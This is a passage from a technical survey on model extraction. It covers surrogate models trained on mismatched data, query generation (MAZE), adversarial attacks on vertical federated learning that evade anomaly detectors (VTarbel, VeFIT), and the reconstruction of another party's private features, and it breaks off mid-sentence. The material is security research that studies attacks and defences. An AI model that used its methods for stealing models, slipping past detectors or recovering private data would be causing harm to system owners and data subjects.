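Disagreement on the victim's data reaches 10% only if the surrogate's errors are all on customers in the oldest group. The surrogate is then wrong about half of these customers, who make up 4% of the auxiliary data but 20% of the victim's. If it were equally reliable for every age, disagreement would stay at 2%. If the auxiliary data had no customers over 65, $C$ would be infinite, and the surrogate could be wrong about every such customer in the victim's data without the attacker noticing.

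Another bound comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one population and then make predictions for another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states a version that goes back to Ben-David and colleagues. In the notation of extraction, it holds with high probability that

$$R_V(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in H} R_A(h) + 2K\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)}{n}} + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_A}\big|f_A(x) - f_V(x)\big| + d_{TV}(p_A, p_V).$$

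On the left is the surrogate's rate of disagreement on the victim's data. The terms on the right are:

- $\min R_A(h)$, the disagreement on auxiliary data of the best surrogate that the chosen architecture $H$ allows. It is large if the surrogate is too simple.
- The square root, which shrinks as the number of queries $n$ grows. $\mathrm{VC}(H)$ measures how flexible the architecture is, and $K$ is a constant.
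- The average difference between $f_A$, the function that labels the auxiliary data, and $f_V$, the function the surrogate should reproduce. In ordinary extraction it is zero, because the victim model itself answers every query.
- The total variation distance between the two distributions, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_A(x) - p_V(x)|$.

More queries reduce only the square-root term, so the last term stays just as large even if the attacker has data on a million customers unlike the victim's.

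In the age example, the total variation distance is (20 + 4 + 16)/2 = 20%. Ignoring the effect of a finite number of queries, 2% disagreement on the auxiliary data means at most 22% on the victim's data, which is a weaker guarantee than the 10% above. But if disagreement on the auxiliary data is 10%, the distance gives a limit of 30%, compared with 50% from the ratio. The distance also stays finite when a group is missing from the auxiliary data, because the bound assumes complete disagreement on that group and still limits disagreement on the others.

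Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* describes sample bias correction, a special case of domain adaptation whose conditions include a shared labelling function, and points to guarantees for importance weighting. An attacker using importance weighting would count each auxiliary sample $p_V(x)/p_A(x)$ times, so each customer over 65 would count five times and each customer under 40 only 0.71 times. Among 1,000 auxiliary customers, the 40 over 65 would carry a fifth of the total weight, and a few odd records among them could distort the surrogate. The attacker also rarely knows the ratios, and weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the auxiliary data.

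Neither bound implies that extraction must fail when the data differ. In the opening example, the three auxiliary points needn't overlap with the retailer's customers, which makes the total variation distance 100%, yet the copy is exact because a linear surrogate is fully determined after (1, 0). *Knockoff Nets* successfully extracted a bird classifier with unrelated photographs, although the distance must also have been close to 100%. Only experiments can show how a particular network behaves outside its training samples.

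### Distances an attacker can compute

Total variation is nearly useless for photographs. Two collections of holiday pictures share no identical image, so comparing the files directly gives a distance of 100%, however similar the pictures look.

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the samples are. It is the smallest average distance over which one has to move the samples of one distribution to turn it into the other:

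$$W(p_A, p_V) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \gamma}\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the two. If every auxiliary sample is at 0 and every victim sample at 0.1, the total variation distance is 100% but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, use an estimate of it to make artificial images more like a handful of real ones.

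A third measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares averages. It applies a function $\phi$ to every sample and measures the distance between the two mean results:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \phi(x'_j) \Big\|.$$

The distance depends on the choice of $\phi$. The samples {−1, 1} and {0, 0} have the same mean, so $\phi(x) = x$ gives a distance of 0. With $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, the means are (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the distance is 1. FORA combines several such functions for this comparison. In this attack, a server copies a client's model by matching embeddings as a group.

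An attacker usually can't compute any of these on the inputs, because it doesn't have the victim's data. But the bank in VFL receives the retailer's genuine embeddings, so Xu and colleagues use MMD to compare the embeddings the server receives with those its surrogate produces. A small distance doesn't prove that the surrogate is a good copy, as the earlier example of a surrogate with a weight of −0.5 showed.

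### Close and distant images

Kariyappa's team ran the Knockoff Nets attack with different auxiliary images against four classifiers. Their surrogates started from random weights, so they couldn't benefit from pre-training shared with the victim. The team also tried two other methods for comparison. One used uniform random noise, and the other was an older method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), which starts with 100 images from the victim's own distribution and alters them slightly to make more queries. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

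| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Auxiliary images | Surrogate, auxiliary images | Surrogate, 100 real images altered | Surrogate, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.25 | CIFAR-10 | 92.77 | 17.16 | 77.68 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.43 | CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 12.80 | 18.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26 | CIFAR-100 | 82.56 | 25.11 | 10.00 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.04 | MNIST | 47.26 | 62.65 | 37.59 |

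In Kariyappa and colleagues' experiments, surrogates trained on auxiliary images reach between 52% (clothes) and 97% (house numbers) of the victim's accuracy. (The paper earlier gives 41% for the clothes surrogate, but in the results 41% is the figure for noise.) They attribute the range to visual similarity, noting that CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but handwritten digits don't resemble clothes.

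That explanation doesn't fit the best result, in which a surrogate trained on images of animals and vehicles copied the house-number classifier almost perfectly. A better explanation is how much the auxiliary data covers the features found in the victim's data. Colour photographs of varied subjects contain many kinds of edges, curves and contrasts, including those that make up a painted number. White strokes on a black background contain few of the textures and filled shapes found in pictures of clothes.

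The JBDA results also support this. JBDA's queries were the closest to the victim's own data, yet it did far worse than noise against the house-number classifier. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between the altered images and the 100 originals. The problem is similar to that of the customer at (1, 1), except that JBDA queries many points near each original.

*SECURITYNET*, the study of public models, makes a much larger comparison. Zhang and colleagues attacked each model first with half of its own training set and then with a subset of ImageNet. The surrogates' average accuracy fell by 19.0% for CIFAR-10 models, 27.8% for SVHN models and 41.7% for CIFAR-100 models. For classifiers of bird species, it fell by 21.4%, even though the attacker had about 100,000 ImageNet images instead of 5,000 training images and ImageNet includes many birds.

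Orekondy's team got a better result on birds, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the pre-training that the victim and surrogate shared. If they are right, part of the apparent tolerance for unrelated data comes from that shared pre-training.

The two studies' results also differ for house numbers. With unrelated photographs as auxiliary data, Kariyappa's surrogate lost almost no accuracy, while Zhang's surrogates lost more than a quarter of theirs. Kariyappa's team used a different network and trained it for 100 passes over the data, compared with 30 for Zhang's team, so the difference may be due to the training as much as the images. It would be unwise to infer a general relationship between similarity and accuracy from either study.

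### Shifted data and missing classes in split learning

Xu and colleagues tested FORA by varying one property of the auxiliary data at a time. They measured how well the server could then reconstruct private images, using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. In these tests, the client ran the first two blocks of its network. CelebA and FFHQ are both face datasets.

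| Private images | Auxiliary images | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 from CINIC-10 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 from CINIC-10, no animals | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 from CINIC-10, only animals | 0.732 |
| CelebA | 10,000 from the CelebA test set | 0.777 |
| CelebA | 10,000 from FFHQ | 0.476 |

Replacing CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10 made almost no difference, but this is a mild test. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes and includes CIFAR-10. Xu's team removed the overlapping images, but the remaining ones were still photographs of the same kinds of subjects, shrunk to the same size.

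Leaving every animal, or every vehicle, out of the auxiliary data moderately reduced FORA's performance. FORA copies how a bottom model turns an image into an embedding, so photographs of lorries can partly substitute for photographs of horses. Auxiliary data containing only vehicles worked better than data containing only animals. Xu and colleagues suspect that the vehicle classes differ more from one another, which would again make coverage the relevant property.

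The face results show that auxiliary data can have the same subject as the victim's data and still be a poor match. Switching to a different collection of faces hurt extraction more than removing all the animals did. Xu and colleagues suggest that face models are more sensitive to how a collection was sampled and how the faces are aligned in the frame. A bank could have the same problem if it bought shopping records with the right columns but different units, rounding or product categories.

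It isn't clear how much of the damage was to the surrogate itself. With FFHQ as auxiliary data, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's embeddings and the client's was 0.778, compared with the 0.810 that FORA reached on CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10 as auxiliary data. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. By this measure, the two surrogates were about equally close to their victims, so some of the damage probably arose in the network that draws the images, which had learned only from FFHQ faces.

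Better data did not make up for PCAT's weaker method. In the comparison, PCAT received 5% of the private CIFAR-10 training set and 10% of CelebA's, but its surrogates reached similarities of only 0.592 and 0.480, respectively. PCAT does not use the client's embeddings, so its surrogate is less likely to reproduce them.

The amount of auxiliary data mattered least. Halving the auxiliary sets left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and cutting the sets to 1,000 and 2,000 images (2% and 1.2% of the size of the private sets) made the reconstructions slightly worse. In the paper's supplement, Xu and colleagues note that the attacker still needs data of the same type as the client's, and that attacking without knowing the type remains an open problem.

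VENOM, a 2026 attack that copies a bottom model partly by preserving which embeddings lie close together, was built for extraction, so its tests bear more directly on stolen models. Zhang and colleagues report that it remains effective with out-of-distribution auxiliary data. *When Usability Becomes a Weakness*, a press account by Machine Heart, identifies that data as CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Both contain small photographs of everyday things, much like CIFAR-10, one of the study's six datasets. A third-party summary of the study describes a moderate loss of effectiveness with CIFAR-100 and a collapse when the attacker used MNIST digits against a CIFAR-10 model. This agrees with Kariyappa's results, in which plain digits were also the worst auxiliary images. Because "out-of-distribution" covers both CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a claim of robustness means little without the names of the datasets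 tested.

### Which samples help most

Within a single collection, some samples are worth much more than others. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, ranked training samples by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The value of a sample $z$ is the average improvement in accuracy $U$ from adding it to a subset $S$ of the other samples:

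$$v(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S} \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}} \big[\,U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)\,\big].$$

For example, a model might be right 50% of the time when trained on neither of two samples, 70% with only the first, 60% with only the second and 72% with both. The first sample adds 20 points if it is added before the second and 12 if it is added after, so its value is the average, 16. The second sample's value is 6. Calculating these values exactly requires training a new model on every subset of the data, so Wen's team used a fast approximation based on nearest neighbours.

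They then used a fixed number of queries on either the most or the least valuable samples. With 1,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 model, the surrogate reached 53.77% accuracy with the most valuable samples and 33.29% with the least valuable. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 19.25% and 9.25%. These gaps compare the two ends of the ranking, so an attacker who now picks samples at random should expect a smaller gain from switching to the most valuable ones.

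Class coverage can't explain the difference between the most and least valuable samples. Wen and colleagues measured the entropy of the class labels, which is 3.322 bits when ten classes are equally common. It was 3.161 bits for the 1,000 most valuable samples and 3.229 bits for the least valuable, so the more valuable set was slightly less balanced.

The valuable samples tended to be typical, with low loss and at some distance from the boundaries between classes, whereas active learning selects samples with the opposite properties. The two are compatible if an attacker with few queries needs clear examples first and difficult ones later. This would fit the mixed results of active learning with small query budgets.

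The advantage disappeared when the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 model with images from CelebA or Tiny ImageNet. The CelebA samples most valuable for telling faces apart were no better than the rest for copying a model that classifies animals and vehicles. An attacker therefore can't reuse one set of high-value queries against every victim. It needs to know the victim's task and have data for it, which means it must already have solved most of the problem of finding suitable data.

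### What the data must cover in VFL

An active party that copies another party's bottom model from pairs of inputs and embeddings only needs auxiliary data that covers that other party's features. The retailer's model $f_B$, for example, does not take credit histories as input, so a sample of shoppers with unusually bad credit is good auxiliary data as long as their purchases vary as much as those of the retailer's other customers.

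This can make the ratio bound much tighter. Summing $p_V(x_A, x_B) \le C\,p_A(x_A, x_B)$ over all values of $x_A$ gives $p_V(x_B) \le C\,p_A(x_B)$, so the ratio for the retailer's features alone is never larger than the ratio for complete rows, and it's often much smaller. Suppose the bank and the retailer together hold 40 independent features, each with a maximum ratio of 1.2. For complete rows, $C$ is $1.2^{40}$, about 1,470, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. For a retailer with ten of the features, it is $1.2^{10}$, about 6.2. The bound also holds for squared errors in the embeddings, which PISTE minimises.

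The features in the retailer's columns still have to vary separately. If everyone in the purchased records buys nappies and baby food in equal amounts, the bank can't tell which of the two the model responds to, just as it couldn't separate $a$ from $b$.

Methods that train through the top model, such as PCAT and SDAR, need complete rows with labels when the bank has its own features, so the larger ratio applies to them.

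Using real outcomes as labels also means that the Ben-David bound's term for the difference between the two labeling functions is no longer zero, as it is in ordinary extraction. The surrogate learns from what people actually did, while a faithful copy should reproduce what the joint model predicts. If the joint model is right about 80% of the auxiliary customers, the two functions differ on the other 20%, and that 20% enters the bound on disagreement. Outcomes from before a recession could differ even more from the joint model's predictions. The joint model's mistakes matter less to an attacker who wants only accurate predictions, but old outcomes would mislead that attacker's surrogate too.

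In return, the top model can make up for missing classes, as it did for the deer in PCAT's tests.

The retailer, by contrast, already has the right features for the right people and lacks only labels. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, the dishonest party trains a surrogate top model on its own features paired with labels, and needs none of the other party's features. Liu and colleagues assume that a passive party knows all the label categories, so it can at least tell which ones are missing from its few labels.

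Those labels can still have different class proportions from the victim's data. Suppose the retailer buys them from its own employees. If 1% of the employees have defaulted but 5% of the customers in the victim's data have, a surrogate that fails on defaulters would score higher in the retailer's own tests than on the victim's data.

Reconstruction attacks by a passive party seem to tolerate some mismatch between the auxiliary data and the victim's data. *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning* (Liu et al., 2025) built a shadow model that mimics the gradients the active party returns, and found that the attack still revealed most details of the images without auxiliary data from the same distribution. This is only weak evidence about extraction, because reconstructing a recognisable image is a less demanding goal than producing a working copy of a top model.

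### Noise and generated queries

An attacker without suitable data can try random noise. This is ideal for a linear model, because random features vary independently, but it is unreliable for image classifiers. In Kariyappa's tests, noise recovered 82% of the victim's accuracy on house numbers, 41% on clothes and 19% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate scored 10.00%, the same as random guessing. A random 32-by-32 colour image almost never contains anything that would make the victim respond as it does to a photograph.

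MAZE replaces noise with queries from a trained generator network. The attack trains the surrogate to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and the victim's on the generated images, and trains the generator to increase it. The generator therefore keeps producing images on which the surrogate's output still differs from the victim's.

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the divergence changes with each pixel, and that depends on the inside of the victim. MAZE estimates it from outside. It moves the image a tiny step $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries the victim again and records the change in the loss $L$:

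$$\hat\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{d\,\big(L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)\big)}{\epsilon}\; u_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If the loss rises from 4 to 4.004 after a step of 0.001, the slope in that direction is about 4.

This takes many queries. With $m = 10$ directions, each image needs 11 queries to improve the generator, and each round uses another five per batch position to train the surrogate. At 128 images per batch, a round takes $128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$ queries, more than two thirds of which only improve the generator. Between rounds, the surrogate also trains again on old queries so that it continues to fit them. This requires no new queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

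With 30 million queries, MAZE reached between 91% and 99% of the victims' accuracy. It beat the surrogates trained on auxiliary images in three of the four cases and did slightly worse on traffic signs. To reach 95%, it needed about 5 million queries on house numbers and about 30 million on CIFAR-10.

At BigML's 2016 prices, 30 million queries would cost $3,000 to $150,000. Querying with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which recovered 89% of the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy, would cost $5 to $250, so an attacker who can find related photographs has little reason to generate images.

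A small amount of real data reduces the number of queries the attacker needs. In MAZE-PD, the attacker has 100 of the victim's training images and also trains the generator to produce images close to these in Wasserstein distance. The table shows how many million queries each version needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy.

| Victim | No real images | 100 real images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | more than 30 | 2.5 |
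| SVHN | 1.25 | 0.675 |
| GTSRB | 30 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 10 |

MAZE-PD and JBDA received the same number of real images. JBDA stayed close to those images and failed. MAZE-PD used them as a guide while searching elsewhere for inputs on which the surrogate and the victim disagreed, which eventually produced surrogates with 97 to 100% of the victims' accuracy.

In split federated learning, the server returns the gradient that MAZE has to estimate, which let EMGAN (2024) work without real images. Against services that return only labels, Oliynyk et al. (2025) tried a fixed pool of generated images. This took far fewer queries than MAZE but produced worse copies than related photographs did.

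Some researchers now rule out generated queries altogether. *Dagger* (2026), an attack on neural networks that process graphs, such as graphs of friendships or payments, limits the attacker to 5% of the victim's training graph, with no synthetic additions. Its threat model excludes artificial samples because they lie outside the range of natural data, which makes them easier to detect for a defence that monitors the distribution of queries.

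In VFL, the bank can use a generator only if the retailer's interface accepts features as input. If it does, generated queries are more useful than they are against a prediction service, because each reply is a whole embedding rather than a prediction.

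## Do attacks prepared on the surrogate work on the victim?

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. To find an effective alteration, the attacker works out how the model's output changes with each part of the input. An attacker without access to the victim model can do this on a surrogate instead. If the victim model also misclassifies the altered input, the attack has transferred.

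Research on attack transfer in VFL mostly considers a dishonest passive party, such as the retailer. The retailer might want the bank to approve particular customers. It might also want its own embedding to determine every prediction, because some systems pay each party according to how much its data contribute. Either way, it needs a surrogate of the bank's top model and can alter only its own part of the input.

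### Why agreement doesn't guarantee transfer

A well-trained surrogate separates the classes in nearly the same places as the victim, so an alteration that carries an input across the surrogate's boundary often carries it across the victim's as well. For small alterations, what matters is the angle $\theta$ between the two models' gradients. Let $s_V$ be the victim's score for "default". If the retailer moves its embedding a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, the victim's score changes by about

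$$\Delta s_V \approx -\varepsilon\, \|\nabla s_V\| \cos\theta.$$

At an angle of 0°, the surrogate is as useful as the victim for preparing the attack. At 90°, the alteration has no effect, and at larger angles it works against the attack.

Two models can agree on every ordinary customer and still have very different gradients. Suppose the victim scores an embedding $(a, b)$ as $2a - b$ and the surrogate scores it as $(a + b)/2$, the two functions used earlier, with a positive score meaning default. If $a = b$ for every ordinary customer, agreement is 100%, but $\cos\theta$ is only 0.32. If the retailer can change only $b$, it can lower $b$ to −2 for a customer at (1, 1). The surrogate's score then falls from 1 to −0.5, so it predicts repayment, but the victim's score rises from 1 to 4, so it still predicts default.

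Agreement between the surrogate and the victim is also an average over ordinary inputs. Altered inputs usually lie outside that distribution, where the bounds on disagreement are of little use. In VFL, the result also depends on the bank's embedding, which the retailer never sees, so a change large enough to win approval for someone with a middling credit history may be too small for someone with a poor one.

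### What the attackers had

Qiu and colleagues introduced an early attack of this kind in 2022, in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models with Adversarial Embedding*. Their attacker trains a surrogate on labelled samples from the same distribution as the training data. It also interferes with joint training so that the top model relies more on the attacker's embedding.

Later attacks require less of the attacker. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu and Jiang, 2025) presents PGAC, which takes its labels from a different kind of image. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends PGAC to graphs under the name SGAC. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of the same name that takes its labels from the victim's own predictions. The dishonest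 party in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* uses an attack called VeFIT.

| Attack | What the surrogate imitates | Labelled data behind it | What else the attacker uses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | The joint prediction | Samples from the training distribution | Interference with training | Victim predicts a chosen class |
| PGAC | The top model | Images of the same classes from another domain | Gradients kept from training | Victim predicts a chosen class |
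| SGAC | The top model | Graphs from another period or country | Gradients kept from training | Victim predicts a chosen class |
| VTarbel | The joint prediction, from the attacker's features alone | The attacker's own records, with the labels the system returned | An estimate of the bank's anomaly detector | Victim predicts a chosen class and accepts the input |
| VeFIT | The top model, from the attacker's embedding alone | 10% of the training labels | Changes to its own bottom model | Victim's accuracy falls |

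The success rate of an attack that targets a chosen class should be compared with how often the victim predicts that class without an attack. With ten equally common classes, an accurate victim does so for about 10% of samples.

### Labels from another domain

PGAC's attacker has its own features for the people or objects in the training set, plus a trained bottom model, but no labels. It therefore uses labelled images of the same kinds of things in another style. In one test, the auxiliary images came from Amazon and covered 31 categories, while the joint model classified webcam pictures from ten of them. Other tests paired sketches with paintings. The attacker usually had 100 labelled images per class.

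The attack adapts the bottom model until a discriminator can no longer distinguish, class by class, the embeddings of borrowed images from those of private ones. It also estimates which borrowed classes occur in the private data by averaging the surrogate's predictions over the private samples, and gives little weight to classes that are rarely predicted. The stored gradients also help, because the surrogate should return similar ones. The attacker has no embedding from the bank, so it gives the surrogate its own embedding twice.

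In SGAC, each party holds some attributes of the same nodes and some of the links between them. One test used older papers from a citation network as auxiliary data and papers from 2016 to 2020 as the victim's data. Another used academic networks from different countries.

The table gives success and agreement in percent. For comparison, the researchers also trained a surrogate on real labelled training data and prepared the attack with the other party's genuine test inputs. They reran Hijack with labels from the other domain, although Hijack isn't designed for such labels.

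| Data | Real data: success | Agreement | PGAC or SGAC: success | Agreement | Hijack: success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (objects) | 99.85 | 95.96 | 95.60 | 91.84 | 65.60 | 44.13 |
| ImageNet-Caltech (objects) | 97.73 | 92.39 | 93.83 | 87.81 | 68.05 | 43.83 |
| DomainNet (drawings and photographs) | 92.85 | 88.17 | 89.44 | 83.78 | 61.89 | 38.04 |
| Ali-CVR (shopping graph) | 97.83 | 92.60 | 85.60 | 78.63 | 55.18 | 40.67 |
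| Arxiv (citation graph) | 91.74 | 88.77 | 80.83 | 73.17 | 52.05 | 38.87 |
| MAG (academic graph) | 94.57 | 90.51 | 83.55 | 75.46 | 58.71 | 41.10 |

Using labels from another domain lowered attack success by about 4 percentage points on images and 11 to 12 on graphs. Graphs from different domains can differ in both their attributes and their links, which may explain the larger drop. PGAC's success on Office-31 also fell from 95.60% to 85.31% when it had 20 labelled images per class instead of 100.

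In these experiments, only the attacker's labelled samples come from elsewhere. Its unlabelled features belong to the samples used in joint training, and its bottom model and stored gradients also come from that training. The labelled data also covers every class of the victim's task, and the attacker knows that its chosen class is among them. The experiments show that an attacker can cope with a change of style, period or country, but they don't test missing classes or show that transfer needs hardly any likeness between the two datasets.

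Liu and Jiang's test on Office-31, which adds the components one at a time, gives the clearest evidence on how transfer relates to agreement. SGAC runs the same kind of test on Ali-CVR. All figures are percentages.

| Components | PGAC: success | Agreement | SGAC: success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.71 | 42.11 | 40.67 | 30.48 |
| Embeddings that emphasise class features | 65.85 | 60.84 | 53.50 | 46.67 |
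| Also matching the two domains by class | 83.77 | 91.84 | 72.34 | 78.63 |
| Also varied stand-ins for the other party's input | 95.60 | 91.84 | 85.55 | 78.63 |

The last two rows have the same agreement, but success rises by 12 to 13 points from the first to the second. The last component leaves the surrogate unchanged. It prepares the alteration against many simulated inputs from the other party, so that the alteration depends less on what that party sends.

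An attack can succeed even when the surrogate is a poor copy of the victim. With none of these components, PGAC's surrogate agreed with the victim on only 42% of samples, but the attack succeeded 53% of the time. Attacks prepared on public pre-trained models, with no copy of the top model, succeeded 50 to 61% of the time on the image data. An attacker who wants one particular class needs only a direction that leads well into that class, not all of the victim's decision boundaries.

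The bank can weaken the surrogate by releasing less gradient information during training, but this makes the joint model less accurate. Keeping at most a quarter of the gradient values and adding noise worked against PGAC, but reduced the joint model's accuracy to 61.38%, compared with about 92% in the paper's ordinary multi-party tests on the same data. Liu and colleagues also trained the top model on examples of altered inputs. This lowered SGAC's success rate by up to 24.35 percentage points for the variant used in training, but a variant not used in training still succeeded more than 81% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 18.65 points.

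### When the bank checks for unusual embeddings

Neither PGAC nor SGAC had to get past an anomaly detector, which rejects embeddings unlike those seen in training. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, Hijack succeeded on 83.68% of samples from a clothing dataset when the bank had no such detector, and on none when it had one. The altered embeddings misled the top model, but they were so extreme that the detector rejected them.

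In VTarbel, the attacker tries to stay within the normal range. The attacker behaves honestly for roughly the first tenth of the samples and stores the predicted labels that the system returns to every party. It builds a surrogate from these labels by model completion, and it estimates what the bank's detector accepts as normal. For the remaining samples, it looks for alterations that make the surrogate predict the chosen class and that the estimated detector accepts.

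Finding auxiliary data similar to the victim's is not a problem here, because the attacker uses data on its own customers and the victim supplies the labels. The surrogate needs few samples. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.22% with a tenth of the test samples and 86.24% with all of them. Extra data improved the estimated detector more.

Tan and colleagues tested two detectors. The first is an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs an embedding and flags it if the reconstruction error is large. The second uses a density estimate to measure how close an embedding is to those from training. The table shows attack success rates in percent for two parties that each hold half of the features. For CIFAR-100, an attack counts as successful if the chosen class is among the five most probable.

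| Data | No attack | Hijack, autoencoder | VTarbel, autoencoder | Hijack, density | VTarbel, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST as a table | 9.31 | 0 | 38.84 | 0 | 38.44 |
| FashionMNIST as a table | 9.56 | 0 | 89.87 | 6.88 | 89.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9.03 | 0 | 90.28 | 58.14 | 88.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3.26 | 0 | 40.77 | 69.18 | 52.55 |
| TREC (questions) | 15.50 | 0 | 90.97 | 22.20 | 90.97 |
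| IMDB (film reviews) | 44.61 | 0 | 96.05 | 0 | 95.84 |

The score of 90.28% on CIFAR-10 is close to the highest possible. The attacker left 1,000 of the 10,000 samples unaltered, so about 99% of the altered ones must have succeeded. The attack was much weaker on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and Hijack beat it on CIFAR-100 when the bank used the density estimate.

VTarbel's surrogate uses only the attacker's features, so it gets worse as the attacker's share shrinks. Embeddings from honest parties can also cancel out the attacker's alteration. On MNIST, the attack's success rate rose from 38.84% with a smaller share of the pixels to 91.97% with a random 60% of them. The extra pixels may not explain the whole improvement, because the pixels were also divided differently.

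PGAC seems far less sensitive to the attacker's share of the features. With 32 other passive parties, its attacker held only 1.51% of the features and still succeeded 85.18% of the time on Office-31. This may be partly because there was no detector, so the attacker was free to send extreme embeddings, which can outweigh those of many honest parties.

A stricter detector would stop more attacks but also reject more honest customers. By default, the bank rejected embeddings more unusual than 95% of those in training. When Tan and colleagues lowered this limit to 30%, VTarbel's success fell to 29.25%, but the detector would then reject about 70% of ordinary training samples. Discarding all but the largest tenth of each embedding's values worked better on CIFAR-10, where success fell from 90.07% to 7.19%, but the joint model's accuracy also fell, from 92.35% to 78.16%.

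### Making the predictions worse, and an audit

VeFIT's attacker succeeds if the bank predicts any incorrect class, so the surrogate only needs to approximate the boundaries between classes. The attacker applies the same perturbation to all its inputs, makes small changes to its bottom model, and keeps the resulting embeddings close to the honest ones.

When the attacker disturbed every sample, the joint model's accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 points across four datasets. On credit card fraud it fell from 97.97% to 48.64%, and on CIFAR-10 from 66.99% to 34.67%. A party could also ruin predictions by sending random numbers, but those would be easy to spot, whereas three existing detectors found only 29.28% of VeFIT's embeddings on average.

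*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* also proposes an audit, VeFIA, which recomputes some embeddings instead of judging whether they look normal. It runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the retailer's processor that the retailer can't read or change. The environment stores a fingerprint of the retailer's records before training and a fingerprint of its bottom model after training. Once the model is in use, the bank secretly selects some customers. The environment checks the fingerprints and recomputes these customers' embeddings with the help of an outside coordinator, and the bank compares the results with the embeddings the retailer sent.

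If the retailer tampers with a share $K$ of $N$ embeddings and the bank checks a share $W$, the probability of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-KN}{WN} \Big/ \binom{N}{WN} \approx 1 - (1-K)^{WN}.$$

The paper says that the audit detects tampering with 99.99% probability once $K$ exceeds 5.4% on average. This threshold ranges from about 0.01% for credit card fraud to 11.21% for CIFAR-10. The formula gives 16.15% for CIFAR-10. Since the formula is exact for random sampling, the measured 11.21% is probably lower because there were too few trials to tell 99.8% from 99.99%. The trusted environment is slow, so the bank could check only 0.35% of the CIFAR-10 samples, or about 52 of 15,000, without delaying predictions.

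At that checking rate, the audit has about a 41% chance of catching a retailer that tampers with 1% of the embeddings, and a 0.35% chance of catching one that alters a single customer's embedding as a favour. The audit therefore protects the bank much better against large-scale sabotage than against a few well-chosen frauds.

It also assumes that the coordinator doesn't collude with the retailer. False records pass the check if the retailer entered them before the environment took the fingerprint. Legitimate updates to a customer's record would also change the fingerprint, so a working system would need a way to approve them.

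### Reconstructing private features

A surrogate can also help an active party recover another party's data. Suppose the bank has a surrogate $\hat f_B$ of the retailer's bottom model and the genuine embeddings $h_{B,i}$ of many customers. It can train a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z_i$ into possible shopping features, until the surrogate's embeddings of those features match the observed ones:

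$$\min_G \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \hat f_B(G(z_i)) - h_{B,i} \big\|_2^2 .$$

The generator's output for customer $i$ is then the bank's estimate of what that customer bought. In an earlier attack by Luo and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues summarise, the generator matches the joint model's predictions instead. Embeddings usually give the generator more information than predictions do.

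The result can't be better than the surrogate. In the earlier example, errors in purchased records gave the bank's surrogate a weight of 0.4 instead of the retailer's 0.5. A customer whose feature is 2 has an embedding of 1. The generator finds the feature that the surrogate maps to 1, which is 2.5. The loss is zero, so the bank can't tell from the training that its estimate is 25% too high.

A surrogate that predicts well can still give poor reconstructions. If a feature has a weight of 0.01 in the retailer's model and 0.02 in the surrogate, the difference barely affects the embedding or the final prediction. But if one embedding value depends on that feature alone, the generator will output half the feature's true value. *Model Rake* measures both reconstruction error and stealing accuracy.

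Even a perfect surrogate can't restore information that the bottom model has removed. The generator may still produce plausible features for a customer, especially if it has learned from auxiliary data what customers usually look like, but those features may not match the real customer's.

The VeFIA audit creates a similar risk, because the trusted environment runs only the first layers of the retailer's model and sends their output $\hat z$ to the coordinator. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* therefore adds a penalty during training on the mutual information $I(x;\hat z)$, which measures how much the output reveals about the retailer's features $x$. It gives a lower limit on the average reconstruction error per feature, for any attack:

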